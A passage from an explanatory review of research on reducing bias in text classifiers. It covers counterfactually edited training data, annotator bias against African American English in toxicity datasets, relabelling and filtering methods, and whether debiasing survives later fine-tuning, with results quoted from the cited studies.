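| Yelp businesses | 85.3 | 89.4 |

BERT got slightly worse on film reviews and clearly better on everything else. Both versions had the same amount of training data, so the extra accuracy came from the edits.

Results were much less encouraging for textual inference, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) fine-tuned RoBERTa on 8,300 sentence pairs, consisting of 1,700 originals and the edits Kaushik's team had collected for them. On MNLI, a test set from more varied sources, this model did no better than one trained on 8,300 unedited pairs. It did do better than a model trained on the 1,700 originals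 alone. But if editing an example takes about as long as writing a new one, as they assume from earlier research, there is no obvious reason to collect edits instead of new pairs.

*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) offers a convincing explanation. For example, a picture caption might describe a lady whose two children are eating a pizza, paired with the statement "The two children near the lady are eating something." An editor can make the statement false by changing "eating" to "drinking", or by changing "two" to "three". If all the editors change the verb, "two" ends up equally common in true and false statements, just as "horror" did in the reviews. The model then learns to ignore numbers, even though a wrong number also makes a statement false.

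The same point can be put in symbols. Let the label y be +1 or −1, and let r be a relevant feature that editors never touch. If the covariance of r and y is c in the original examples, it is −c in the edited copies, because each copy keeps r and reverses y. With equal numbers of both:

Cov(r, y) = ½c + ½(−c) = 0

The method therefore can't distinguish an irrelevant word from a relevant one that nobody edited. Using a simplified linear model, Joshi and He proved that training on the edits can produce larger errors on new data than training without them if the edited features carry too little of the relevant information.

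Joshi and He then looked for this effect in real edits, sorted by type, such as inserting words, changing numbers or adding a negation. RoBERTa trained on 700 original pairs and 700 insertions scored 79.3% on test pairs also made by insertion. On pairs made by negation it scored only 55.0%, while a model trained on the same amount of ordinary data scored 69.3%. Accuracy on MNLI rose as they included more types of edit without increasing the total amount of data, so variety helps. But even the full range of edits made no real difference to BERT (60.2% against 59.7% without edits) and made RoBERTa worse (70.0% against 73.8%). They suggest that RoBERTa, which had more pretraining, could already learn from ordinary examples most of what it would learn from the edits.

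The edits also strengthened a shortcut in the data. Statements containing "no" or "not" were already more likely to be contradictions, and the edited examples made this imbalance worse. On MNLI pairs that contained a negation but no contradiction, accuracy was 55.7% after training with the edits and 63.3% after training without them.

Sentiment probably suits the method because editors have fewer kinds of words to cover. Sen, Samory and colleagues (2021), in *How Does Counterfactually Augmented Data Impact Models for Social Computing Constructs?*, found that 98% of the sentiment edits changed a word that expresses a positive or negative feeling. A sentiment classifier can work mostly from such words, whereas almost any word can decide whether one sentence follows from another.

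### What editors change in sexist and hateful posts

The same 2021 paper examined edits to sexist and hateful posts. One editor made "Females should not commentate on sport" harmless by replacing "Females" with "AI". Another changed a post that called immigrants the antithesis of hard work to be about "my brother". Both edits keep the insult but no longer direct it at the group. Of the sexism edits, 79% changed a gendered word. The hate speech edits were more varied, with 23% changing an identity term and 55% changing a word that expresses feeling.

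Training on these edits improved BERT's results on new datasets. Macro F1, which averages the F1 scores for harmful and harmless posts, rose from 0.56 to 0.66 for sexism and from 0.63 to 0.66 for hate speech. On posts from the original source, it fell from 0.84 to 0.81 for sexism and from 0.98 to 0.93 for hate speech.

Sen and colleagues examined the word weights in a simpler classifier, a logistic regression, to see what had changed. Without edited examples in the training data, the most important words for sexism included "football". With them, gendered words gained importance, and for hate speech so did slurs aimed at particular groups. In their 2021 paper, they consider this progress, since sexism has more to do with gender than with football, but they warn that such a classifier might flag people who are only reporting abuse.

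An invented example shows how the edits produce this result. Suppose we start with 100 sexist posts and 100 harmless ones, then replace half of the harmless posts with edited versions of 50 sexist posts. Of those 50 sexist posts, 45 contained a gendered word, and the editors removed it from 40 of them. Ten contained "sport", which the editors did not remove.

| | Sexist posts | Harmless posts | Share that are sexist |
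|---|---|---|---|
| "Sport", original data | 20 | 4 | 83% |
| "Sport", with edits | 20 | 12 | 63% |
| Gendered word, original data | 90 | 40 | 69% |
| Gendered word, with edits | 90 | 25 | 78% |

The edits make "sport" a weaker clue, as intended, but they also make gendered words such as "females" a stronger one. The edits often make a post harmless by removing such a word, so they add many harmless posts without gendered words but few about women.

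A classifier that stops using one shortcut may also adopt another instead of learning the right rule. In *Does Data Augmentation Improve Generalization in NLP?*, Jha, Lovering and Pavlick (2020) trained small networks on sequences of numbers. The correct label depended on a rule, such as whether the same number appeared twice in a row, although the presence of the number 2 usually predicted the label too. Counterexamples taught the networks to stop relying on the 2, but when the rule was hard to detect, the networks often failed to learn it. Sexism classifiers may have the same problem, because judging whether a remark about women is sexist is much harder than noticing that it mentions women.

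### The test on harmless posts

Sen, Samory and colleagues (*Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, 2022) tested whether training on edited posts made models wrongly flag more posts. Their sexism training data contained 1,244 sexist posts, 1,610 harmless ones and 912 harmless edits of sexist posts. Their hate speech data contained 6,524 hateful posts, 5,767 harmless ones and 10,948 edits that turned hateful posts harmless or harmless posts hateful. They trained BERT and logistic regression models either on original posts alone or on a mix of original and edited posts. Edits made up about half of the mix for hate speech and a quarter for sexism.

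They used two kinds of test. The first was a set of tweets with gendered words or identity terms, taken from other datasets, including 1,046 harmless tweets for sexism and 865 for hate speech. The second was HateCheck, a set of 3,728 short test cases that cover 29 difficulties, such as harmless words that look like slurs. For sexism they used only the HateCheck cases about women, of which 136 were harmless. The table shows the false positive rate (FPR) and the share of sexist or hateful posts that each classifier missed.

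| Test and classifier | FPR, original data | FPR, with edits | Missed, original data | Missed, with edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexism, tweets, BERT | 16% | 37% | 64% | 33% |
| Sexism, tweets, logistic regression | 19% | 29% | 71% | 56% |
| Sexism, HateCheck, BERT | 32% | 49% | 57% | 41% |
| Sexism, HateCheck, logistic regression | 32% | 60% | 65% | 32% |
| Hate, tweets, BERT | 36% | 43% | 44% | 24% |
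| Hate, tweets, logistic regression | 12% | 31% | 93% | 53% |
| Hate, HateCheck, BERT | 24% | 8% | 35% | 13% |
| Hate, HateCheck, logistic regression | 45% | 50% | 47% | 28% |

The false positive rate rose in seven of the eight comparisons, and more than doubled for BERT on the sexism tweets. It fell only for BERT on HateCheck's hate speech cases, from 24% to 8%. The original model had flagged harmless sentences such as "I absolutely adore Muslims", and training on the edited data helped correct this. Sen and colleagues suggest this is because most hate speech edits changed words that express feeling, so the model learned more about the difference between praise and abuse.

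Macro F1 rose in all eight comparisons, including the seven with more wrongful flags. On the sexism tweets, for example, at the rates in the table, BERT trained with edits wrongly flagged about 387 of the 1,046 harmless tweets, up from 167 without them. It also missed about 389 of the 1,178 sexist tweets, down from 754. Misses fell by more than wrongful flags rose, so overall accuracy increased from about 59% to 65%. A developer who looked only at overall scores would choose the edited data, and would more than double the number of harmless tweets about gender that the classifier flags. Some of those tweets would be from women describing the sexism they have faced.

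Part of this increase may have come from the classifiers flagging more posts of every kind. A lower threshold also produces more false positives and fewer misses, and the 2022 paper doesn't compare the classifiers at matched thresholds. It also doesn't report a separate FPR for harmless posts without gendered words or identity terms, so we can't tell how much the FPR gap between posts with and without these words widened. Still, a lower threshold can't fully explain the worse results on data from the training source, where BERT's FPR on posts with gendered words rose from 21% to 41% and its macro F1 on them fell from 0.81 to 0.76.

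### Which edits do the most harm

Sen and colleagues also separate edits by what they change. "Construct-driven" edits change the defining feature of the problem, meaning gendered words for sexism and identity terms for hate speech. "Construct-agnostic" edits work by other means, such as adding a negation. They trained further models using each type alone and an equal mixture of the two, with edits making up 20% of the training data.

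On HateCheck, the models trained only on construct-driven edits had the highest false positive rate (FPR) for both sexism and hate speech. On the tweets, they had the highest FPR for hate speech, but there was no clear ranking for sexism. The differences were modest for BERT on posts from the training source. Its FPR for sexism was 29% with construct-driven edits, 27% with construct-agnostic edits and 25% with the mixture. For hate speech it was 8%, 0% and 2% respectively, but that test had only about 40 harmless posts, so 8% is about three posts.

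The most useful result comes from HateCheck's hate speech cases, where the construct-driven edits raised the false positive rate without improving macro F1. A developer could therefore use the mixture and avoid some wrongful flags without lowering overall performance. This agrees with Joshi and He's finding that variety matters. A mixture includes harmless posts that still name a group, a kind of example that the construct-driven edits mostly remove.

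### Edits written by language models

Language models can write edits far more cheaply than people, but their edits don't always flip the label. *People Make Better Edits* (Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues, 2023) compared human edits with those from ChatGPT and two smaller models, Flan-T5 and Polyjuice. Flan-T5 changed a claim that men are "more willing" than women to take risks into one that they are "less willing", which is still a sexist generalisation. In a manual check of 100 edits per model and task, ChatGPT failed to flip the label in 14% of the sexism edits and 42% of the hate speech edits, and the smaller models did worse.

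RoBERTa classifiers trained on ChatGPT's edits nevertheless came close to those trained on human edits when tested on new datasets. Human edits were best for hate speech, and a mixture of human and machine edits was best for sexism. These comparisons used macro F1, which does not measure how many harmless posts about particular groups the classifiers flagged. The 2023 paper gives some reason to worry about this, because adding an identity term is a common way to make a harmless post hateful, and this strengthens the link between the term and hate.

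Later methods use models to try to produce more varied or more precise edits, but better models have not yet made the benefit of training on such edits reliable. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) lets a model make larger changes than human editors usually do, and its edits beat human edits for sentiment in some settings. *SALAD* (2025) prompts a language model to change the parts of speech that most affect the label. *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026) tests edits by three language models in six languages and reports "mixed signals" about whether training on them improves performance and robustness.

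Human edits have flaws too, because a minimal edit can apparently leave the correct label in doubt. Wang and Song's *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) tested four current language models on Kaushik's film reviews. The models' answers matched the label on 78–90% of the reviews that people had edited from negative to positive, and on 94–98% of the others. For the reviews that all four got wrong, the models' explanations often cited leftover negativity or sarcasm.

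Wang and Song also ran the four models on HateCheck, using prompts without further training. When they compared sentences that were identical except for the group named, most of the differences in false positives disappeared. The larger problem was missed hate against women. One model, Hy4 Preview, missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about other groups. It classified "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike, but flagged the same sentence about trans people. Giving more weight to the word "women" might help the model catch that sentence, but would also risk the wrongful flags that Sen and colleagues found in 2022.

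## Correcting annotator bias against African American English

Developers who swap gendered words or collect human edits change the text of their examples but mostly trust the labels, which can also be biased. African American English (AAE) is a variety of English common among African Americans. If annotators mistake friendly tweets in AAE for insults, a classifier trained on their labels will learn to flag AAE. Adding more tweets labelled by the same people would repeat the mistake. In the main experiment on this problem, correcting the labels reduced the bias more than filtering the data or changing the training procedure did, and some of the improvement carried over to a second collection of tweets.

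### Labels that follow dialect

Perspective, Jigsaw's public tool for scoring toxicity, once scored "I saw him yesterday" at 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" at 95%, although the two sentences mean the same thing in African American English. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) traced this kind of error to the training labels.

They studied two widely used collections of tweets. In *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language* (2017), Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues asked crowd workers to label about 25,000 tweets as hate speech, offensive or neither. In *Large Scale Crowdsourcing and Characterization of Twitter Abusive Behavior* (2018), Founta, Djouvas and colleagues had workers label about 100,000 tweets as hateful, abusive, spam or normal.

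Neither dataset records who wrote the tweets, so Sap and colleagues estimated how likely each tweet was to be AAE with a program that analyzes its words. The program's developers built it from census data on race and 60 million tweets with known locations. The estimated probability had a correlation of 0.42 with the "offensive" label in Davidson's dataset and 0.35 with the "abusive" label in Founta's.

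A few swear words could have produced these correlations, so the team recalculated them, each time leaving out tweets that contained a different word. Almost all of the correlations persisted. The exception was a weaker correlation of 0.14 with Founta's "hateful" label, which fell to 0.05 without tweets containing a slur that many Black speakers have reclaimed as a friendly term.

Classifiers trained on the two datasets reproduced the pattern. The one trained on Davidson's data wrongly labeled 46% of inoffensive AAE tweets as offensive, compared with 9% of inoffensive tweets in white-aligned English (the program's category for English typical of white users). The one trained on Founta's data wrongly labeled 26% of AAE tweets as abusive, compared with 4.5% of white-aligned tweets.

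The bias also carried over to new data. Sap and colleagues ran both classifiers on tweets from people who had reported their own race in a survey. The Davidson classifier rated 20.0% of tweets by African American authors as offensive and 13.5% of those by white authors. The Founta classifier rated 10.8% and 7.4% as abusive, respectively. Nobody had labelled these tweets for toxicity, so the gap measures bias only if both groups write toxic tweets equally often.

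### Telling annotators about the dialect

The correlations alone can't show that annotators were at fault, because the AAE tweets in these datasets might have been more offensive. Sap and colleagues tested this by having three groups of workers rate the same 1,351 tweets from the two datasets, with five ratings per tweet from each group. One group saw only the tweet, another also saw its likely dialect, and the third also saw the likely race of its author. The table gives the share of ratings in which workers called an AAE tweet offensive.

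| What annotators saw | Could offend anyone | Offends the annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Tweet only | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Tweet and likely dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Tweet and author's likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

Both kinds of information significantly lowered the ratings of whether a tweet could offend anyone. Only the information about race had a significant effect on whether annotators said a tweet offended them personally. Since the tweets were the same, the difference must come from the annotators and their instructions.

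Besides naming the tweet's dialect, the instructions told workers that certain words, and the suffix "-ass", are harmless in AAE. The experiment can't separate the effects of the two. This may not matter to somebody building a dataset, since the explanation is easy to include. A greater worry, which Sap and colleagues acknowledge, is that workers may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. Garg and colleagues warn of the opposite risk, that telling annotators about an author's background can bring out their prejudices. The team also did not train a classifier on the ratings, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement would carry over to a model.

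### What annotators believe

In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) studied which annotators give which ratings. In one study, 641 Americans rated the same 15 posts. In another, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six people rating each post, as in an ordinary annotation project. Participants also answered questions about their politics and beliefs, including those on a standard scale of racist beliefs that measures denial of racial inequality and resentment of minorities.

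People's beliefs strongly predicted how racist they found anti-Black posts. In the study with 15 posts, people who scored higher on the racist beliefs scale rated these posts as less racist (a correlation of −0.57), as did conservatives (−0.44). People who thought hate speech does serious harm rated them as more racist (0.53).

The associations for AAE were much weaker. In the same study, people who scored higher on the racist beliefs scale were slightly more likely to call AAE posts racist (0.09), and none of the beliefs predicted how offensive people found the posts. The pattern was clearer in the larger set of posts, which included 270 AAE tweets from Founta's dataset, some of them vulgar. Conservative annotators rated these tweets as more offensive and more racist.

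Sap and colleagues expected white annotators to rate AAE as more toxic than Black annotators did, but found no significant difference. Only 13% of the 641 participants were Black, so the researchers could have missed a small difference. Still, the result suggests that hiring a more racially mixed team may not be enough to correct the labels. Sap and colleagues recommend including annotators who speak AAE or understand that its typical words are not inherently toxic.

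Annotators' views may also affect a finished product's scores. Perspective's scores for anti-Black posts correlated more strongly with the racism ratings of annotators who scored high on the racist beliefs scale (0.29) than with those of annotators who scored low (0.17). The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and Sap and colleagues describe this part of their work as a pilot.

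### Three ways to correct one dataset

In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021) compared the main corrections on Founta's dataset. They dropped the spam and merged "hateful" and "abusive" into one toxic label, which left 32,000 toxic and 54,000 non-toxic tweets. They then fine-tuned RoBERTa-large with each correction below.

**Debiased training** changes the training procedure and leaves the data alone, so it serves here as a comparison for the data-level methods. It pairs RoBERTa with a much simpler "bias-only" model that sees only the suspect features, such as counts of swear words and identity terms, or the estimated dialect. During training, the two models make a joint prediction. If p(c) is RoBERTa's probability for label c and b(c) is the bias-only model's, the joint probability is proportional to

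p(c) × b(c)^g

where g is a number, learned for each tweet, that sets how much weight the bias-only model gets. Suppose a tweet contains a swear word, the bias-only model gives it a 90% chance of being toxic, and g is 1. If RoBERTa has no opinion and says 50%, the joint prediction is 90%. When the tweet really is toxic, little error remains, so RoBERTa has little reason to learn anything about the swear word. When the tweet is harmless, the error is large, and RoBERTa has to find something in the context to correct it. After training, the developers discard the bias-only model and use RoBERTa alone.

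**Filtering** removes examples that seem too easy, on the theory that a model can often get them right with a shortcut. Zhou and colleagues tried two filters, each time keeping 33% of the training data and the original balance of labels. AFLite repeatedly trains a group of simple classifiers on parts of the data, tests them on the rest, and removes examples that most of them get right. DataMaps trains a full model and records its confidence in each example's correct label during training. Confidence stays high for "easy" examples, stays low for "hard" ones, and fluctuates for "ambiguous" ones. The team trained a separate classifier on each type, and another on a random third of the data as a control.

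For **relabelling**, Zhou and colleagues assumed that an AAE tweet should have the same label as a faithful translation into white-aligned English. They gave GPT-3, a large language model from 2020, four example translations and asked it to translate the AAE tweets in the training data. For instance, "don't be mad if I forget about yo ass" became "don't be mad if I forget about you". If an AAE tweet was labelled toxic but a toxicity classifier rated its translation harmless, they changed the tweet's label to non-toxic. This changed 954 of 8,260 labels, or 12%. Three of the researchers checked 50 of the changes and on average agreed with 84%.

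### Filtered data, biased models

The team first measured how strongly certain words were linked to toxicity. The table covers harmless identity terms, such as "gay" and "Muslim", and swear words that don't refer to any group. "Link" is the correlation in the training data between containing such a word and being labeled toxic. FPR is the trained classifier's false positive rate on test tweets that contain one.

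| Training method | Link, identity terms | FPR, identity terms | Link, swear words | FPR, swear words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tweets | 0.04 | 10.2% | 0.67 | 64.7% |
| Debiased training | 0.04 | 11.2% | 0.67 | 44.6% |
| Random third | 0.03 | 9.3% | 0.67 | 67.2% |
| AFLite | 0.04 | 11.3% | 0.60 | 68.0% |
| DataMaps, ambiguous | 0.01 | 7.4% | 0.58 | 64.4% |
| DataMaps, hard | 0.01 | 6.3% | 0.58 | 62.0% |
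| DataMaps, easy | 0.08 | 5.9% | 0.77 | 60.3% |

Filtering weakened the links in the data, yet the classifiers still wrongly flagged most harmless tweets that contained swear words. AFLite reduced the link for swear words from 0.67 to 0.60, but the classifier's FPR rose slightly. The easy examples had the strongest links, but the classifier trained on them had the lowest FPR of any filtered model for both kinds of word. The strength of the links in the training data is therefore a poor guide to how a model will behave.

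One possible reason is that a correlation of 0.58 is still strong. Another is that RoBERTa may already associate swearing with hostility from its pretraining. Some test labels are also wrong, which makes it harder to tell which classifier is better. Zhou and colleagues found harmless tweets labelled toxic in the test set, including one whose author complained of being so annoying that "I even piss myself off". They highlight three errors, and the classifier trained on easy examples agreed with the annotators on all of them.

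Debiased training cut the false positive rate for swear words by 20 points but reduced overall accuracy from 94.2% to 90.4%. It did not improve results for harmless identity terms. For slurs and other possibly offensive names for groups, most of the classifiers had a false positive rate of 85.7%. The rates in this category differ by multiples of one fourteenth, so they were probably calculated from only about 14 harmless tweets, which is too few to rank the methods.

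The researchers tested whether the corrections would help on different text, using 3,000 sentences that people had written to fool toxicity classifiers. The 300 toxic ones contain almost no swear words, as in "Cheese is made by french people who smell." Debiased training improved the F1 score on this test and filtering did not, although every model did badly. Filtering may have failed to help because it left only a third of the data for training. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2024) offer the same explanation in *Take its Essence, Discard its Dross!*, which reports a similar test on 6,000 such sentences. Their models trained on filtered data got F1 scores of about 80 and 82. A model trained on all the tweets scored 86 with the team's own correction, which subtracts the part of a toxicity score that comes from the suspect words alone.

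### Relabelled tweets and a second dataset

To test relabelling, which targeted dialect bias, Zhou and colleagues measured the false positive rate on AAE tweets in Founta's test set. They also ran each classifier on 12,000 tweets from the survey of people who had reported their race, and compared how often it flagged tweets by white and African American users.

| Training method | Link between AAE and toxicity | FPR on AAE tweets | Flagged, white authors | Flagged, African American authors | Gap (points) |
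|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tweets, original labels | 0.41 | 16.8% | 7.2% | 12.6% | 5.4 |
| Debiased training | 0.41 | 16.1% | 7.5% | 12.6% | 5.1 |
| Random third | 0.40 | 16.7% | 8.3% | 13.2% | 5.0 |
| AFLite | 0.36 | 16.8% | 7.3% | 11.6% | 4.3 |
| DataMaps, ambiguous | 0.30 | 16.0% | 6.8% | 12.2% | 5.4 |
| DataMaps, hard | 0.29 | 13.7% | 6.4% | 11.7% | 5.3 |
| DataMaps, easy | 0.53 | 19.5% | 8.5% | 16.3% | 7.8 |
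| AAE tweets relabelled | 0.35 | 12.7% | 6.9% | 10.6% | 3.7 |

Relabelling reduced the false positive rate on AAE tweets by about four points, while debiased training reduced it by less than one. Relabelling also did better than training on the hard examples, even though the hard examples had a weaker link between AAE and toxicity than the relabelled data, so a developer who chose between the two datasets by comparing that link would have chosen the less effective one.

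The last column matters most for transfer. Training on the hard examples lowered the FPR on AAE tweets by three points in Founta's test set but hardly changed the gap between African American and white authors in the survey tweets. AFLite narrowed the gap by one point but did not lower the FPR. Only relabelling clearly helped on both. It reduced the gap by about a third. Flags fell by 16% on African American authors' tweets and by 4% on white authors' tweets, so the improvement did not come from simply flagging less of everything.

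This is the most direct evidence that corrected labels can help on another dataset, but it is limited. Of the 4,132 people in the survey, 374 were African American. If they tweeted about as much as everyone else, they wrote roughly 1,100 of the 12,000 tweets, and the improvement amounts to about 20 fewer flagged tweets. The survey tweets also come from the same platform as the training data, so the test involves a new dataset but little domain shift.

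Zhou and colleagues only changed labels from toxic to non-toxic, and only on AAE tweets, so some drop in false positives was almost guaranteed. The paper doesn't include a control that changes 954 randomly chosen labels, which would show how much the translations contributed. A translation can also remove a real insult along with the dialect, and the classifiers that judged the translations were trained on the original labels. Zhou and colleagues call the method a proof of concept and advise against using it in practice, partly because GPT-3 had probably seen little AAE. They recommend translations written by people, and annotators who speak AAE.

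Filtering has trouble with biased labels because it would have to delete most of the AAE tweets. *Mitigating Racial Biases in Toxic Language Detection with an Equity-Based Ensemble Framework* (Halevy, Harris and colleagues, 2021) found that 84% of the AAE tweets in Founta's dataset were labelled toxic, compared with 26% of other tweets. To bring the toxic share of 100 AAE tweets down from 84% to 26% by deletion, a developer would have to remove about 78 of the 84 toxic tweets, even while keeping all 16 harmless ones. Relabelling 12% of the toxic tweets keeps all 100 and turns 10 of them into harmless examples of AAE, which the dataset badly lacks. The toxic share would still be 74%, so it's not surprising that a large gap remained.

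### The same methods on Davidson's dataset

Zhou and colleagues also tried filtering and debiased training on Davidson's dataset, and they describe the results as degenerate. After they merged the labels "hate speech" and "offensive", 83% of the tweets counted as toxic. The half that DataMaps selected as easy was 99.7% toxic, so it was nearly useless for training a classifier. In the hard half, the link between AAE and toxicity rose from 0.41 to 0.44, whereas the same filter had reduced it from 0.41 to 0.29 on Founta's data.

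This probably happens because a model can classify 83% of Davidson's tweets correctly by calling everything toxic, which makes the harmless tweets the hard ones. The filter keeps a larger share of these, so the sample is better balanced, and the existing difference between AAE and other tweets then produces a stronger correlation between AAE and toxic labels.

Debiased training raised the false positive rate from 25.0% to 28.6% on tweets with harmless identity terms and from 63.6% to 72.7% on tweets with swear words. Each increase may be a single tweet, since the percentages match a change from 7 to 8 wrongly flagged tweets out of 28 in the first group and out of 11 in the second. The filtering results are better evidence that how well the methods work depends on the dataset.

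The difference comes from how the two teams collected their tweets. Davidson and colleagues searched Twitter for terms from Hatebase, an online list of words and phrases that internet users had identified as hate speech, and took a random sample of the results, so every tweet contains a listed term. Founta and colleagues sampled a large part of their dataset at random and "boosted" it with tweets that were likely to be abusive. According to *HateCheck* (2020), they chose the extra tweets by negative sentiment and by offensive words from Hatebase.

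Searching for listed words also affects whose tweets end up in the dataset. Halevy and colleagues classified about 20% of Davidson's tweets as AAE, compared with 1.4% of Founta's. Of the AAE tweets in Davidson's dataset, 98% are labeled toxic, so Halevy and colleagues' test set contained only about 13 harmless ones, too few to measure a false positive rate reliably. The number of AAE tweets also depends on the definition. Halevy and colleagues counted a tweet as AAE if the dialect program gave it a probability of at least 60%, and found 1,265 in Founta's dataset. Zhou and colleagues assigned each tweet its most likely dialect, and found 8,260 AAE tweets among the toxic ones alone.

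Collecting tweets with a word list can also teach a classifier clues that are useless outside the resulting dataset. Hatebase contains "charlie", "bird" and "yankees", which some people use as insults but which are nearly always harmless. The search brought in many harmless tweets with these words, so a simple classifier that Sap and colleagues trained on Davidson's data in 2019 treated the words as evidence that a tweet was not hateful. *Evolving Hate Speech Online* (2025) gives "India" as another harmless word on the list.

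Annotators' instructions also affect how they label AAE tweets. Davidson and colleagues told workers that an offensive word doesn't by itself make a tweet hate speech, and gave them a separate label, "offensive", for tweets that were offensive but not hateful. According to Halevy and colleagues, the workers labelled 4% of AAE tweets and 6% of other tweets as hate speech. In Founta's dataset, 21% of AAE tweets and 4% of other tweets were labelled hateful. Lowering the hate score of AAE tweets would therefore address a real imbalance in Founta's labels but create a new one in Davidson's, unless the developer merges the categories first.

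Combining datasets does not fix these problems. When Halevy and colleagues merged tweets from four datasets, BERT wrongly flagged 30% of harmless AAE tweets, compared with 23% when they used Founta's data alone. They also tried two existing changes to the training procedure and their own system, which passes suspected toxic AAE tweets to a second classifier trained on AAE. Their system helped somewhat, lowering the false positive rate on Founta's data from 23% to 18%. They then read the 17 AAE tweets on which the system disagreed with the labels in one run on the merged data, and judged six of those labels to be wrong. Test labels with the same bias as the training labels can thus make a successful correction look like a loss of accuracy. Halevy and colleagues concluded that someone needs to relabel the data or collect a new dataset.

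### Disagreement as information

Relabelling assumes that each tweet has a correct label, an assumption many researchers reject for toxicity. In Founta's dataset, at least four of the five annotators agreed on only 56% of the tweets. Sap and colleagues argued in 2021 that reducing toxicity ratings to a majority vote is inadequate, and that developers should consider modelling how ratings vary between annotators or between people with different beliefs.

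The simplest way to do this is to train on the share of annotators who chose each label. Suppose three of five annotators call a tweet toxic. A majority vote turns this into a plain "toxic", and training pushes the classifier's probability p towards 1. If q is the share who said toxic, here 0.6, the developer can instead minimise

−[q log p + (1 − q) log(1 − p)]

which is smallest when p = q. The classifier then learns to answer 60%, and a moderator can see that people would disagree about the tweet. Garg and colleagues describe work by Gordon and colleagues that estimated how well existing models perform once you account for disagreement. Performance dropped more for subjective tasks such as toxicity detection than for objective ones such as recognising images.

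The approach keeps information that relabelling discards, but it doesn't remove annotator bias. If four of five annotators misread a greeting in AAE as an insult, the classifier learns to give it an 80% probability of being an insult. That figure depends on whom the dataset's builders hired, and three-quarters of the workers in Sap and colleagues' 2019 experiment were white. Modelling each group of annotators separately would show how their judgements differ, but somebody would still have to decide which group's judgement to use when removing posts.

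How to handle disagreement between annotators depends on its cause. Some annotators find all swearing offensive and others don't, and neither group is mistaken. But an annotator who doesn't know that "his ass" can simply mean "him" has misunderstood the sentence. It makes sense to model the first kind of disagreement and correct the second, but in practice they are hard to separate because a dataset usually records the answer but not the reason for it. The drop in ratings after workers learned about the dialect suggests that at least part of the bias against AAE comes from misunderstanding.

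Another response is to write stricter rules so that annotators disagree less. *Mitigating Biases to Embrace Diversity* (Hou, 2024) proposes rules under which a post is toxic only if it is aggressive and explicitly targets other people. An AAE tweet in which a woman uses two strong words to say how much she likes her boyfriend therefore counts as harmless. Two annotators who followed these rules agreed on 92.5% of 400 tweets from Davidson's dataset, compared with 76.5% for two who used their own judgement. Only the first pair were trained linguistics students, so the rules may not explain the whole difference.

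Hou also reports that none of the four annotators agreed with Davidson's original labels more often than chance would predict. That is hard to believe, because ratings from Sap and colleagues' control group correlated at 0.59 with the labels in the same dataset. Different instructions can explain some disagreement, but probably not chance-level agreement from people who received no special rules.

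To test the rules on a mixture of sources, Hou had GPT-4 apply them to 1,942 posts from four datasets, including Reddit posts in AAE, and fine-tuned RoBERTa on the resulting labels. On the 400 Davidson tweets, this model's macro F1 was 0.84 when measured against one rule-following annotator's labels and 0.86 against the other's. A model trained on 2,438 tweets with Davidson's original labels scored 0.73 and 0.74. However, the first model had an advantage because its training labels followed the same rules as the test labels, and Hou did not measure false positives on AAE separately. The experiment shows that a model can learn a consistent set of rules from varied data, but it provides little evidence about whether the corrected labels made the model less biased elsewhere.

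In all of these experiments, the classifier was tested without any further training. A company that adopted Zhou and colleagues' relabelled model would probably fine-tune it on its own posts, labelled by its own annotators. Those labels could easily conflict with the corrected ones, since Garg and colleagues describe a study in which classifiers trained on one group of annotators' labels did poorly on labels from other groups. If the company's annotators also misread AAE, the old association could return. Jin and colleagues examined this risk by transferring models from Founta's dataset to Davidson's.

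## Debiasing a model once before fine-tuning it elsewhere

If debiasing survived further training, one organisation could debias a model and everyone who later fine-tuned it would benefit. Jin and colleagues provide the strongest early evidence that this can work. When they debiased models once and then fine-tuned them on other datasets, the results were usually less biased than when they started from models that had not been debiased. But the extra round of training explains much of the improvement, and debiasing a model directly on the new dataset usually worked far better.

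Their methods change the training objective (the quantity that training minimises) and leave the examples and labels alone. The experiment therefore tests whether a model corrected in this way can stay corrected during fine-tuning, but not whether a correction made by swapping, adding or relabelling data would last.

### Two stages and six datasets

In the first stage, the team fine-tuned RoBERTa on an upstream dataset while applying a bias correction. They then kept the model's encoder, which turns text into numbers, and replaced its small final layer, which turns those numbers into a label, with an untrained one. In the second stage, they fine-tuned the whole model on a downstream dataset without any correction.

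They studied three kinds of bias, with two datasets for each:

| Bias | Datasets | Task | Main test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful flags on identity terms | Gab Hate Corpus, Stormfront | Detecting hate speech | Template sentences |
| Wrongful flags on AAE | Founta, Davidson | Detecting toxicity | 20,000 tweets in AAE |
| Gender stereotypes | BiasBios, OntoNotes | Predicting occupations, resolving pronouns | TPR gap, WinoBias |

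Gab is a social network, Stormfront is a white supremacist forum, and BiasBios is a collection of online biographies. The template test resembles Dixon and colleagues' and uses the same sum of differences in false positive rate (FPR). The paper gives no unit for these totals, so they are useful mainly for comparing models. For hate speech, the team also used harmless New York Times sentences that each mention one of 25 groups.

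In the hate speech and toxicity experiments, each classifier's threshold was set where its false positive rate equaled its false negative rate. This makes it harder for a classifier to look less biased just by flagging fewer posts.

### The two training objectives

Explanation regularisation penalises a classifier for relying on suspect words. Let W be a list of such words, and let φ(w, x) be the importance of word w in text x, measured as the change in the classifier's prediction when w is removed. Training minimises

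ℓ + α Σ φ(w, x)²

where ℓ is the ordinary classification error, the sum covers every word in x that is also in W, and α sets the strength of the penalty. For hate speech, W contained the 25 identity terms and α was 0.03. If removing "Muslim" from "I am a Muslim" changed the prediction by 2, the penalty would be 0.03 × 2² = 0.12. Halving the word's influence would cut the penalty to 0.03.

For dialect, W contained 50 words that were typical of AAE and strongly influenced a simple classifier. The method therefore depends on a word list, as gender swapping does.

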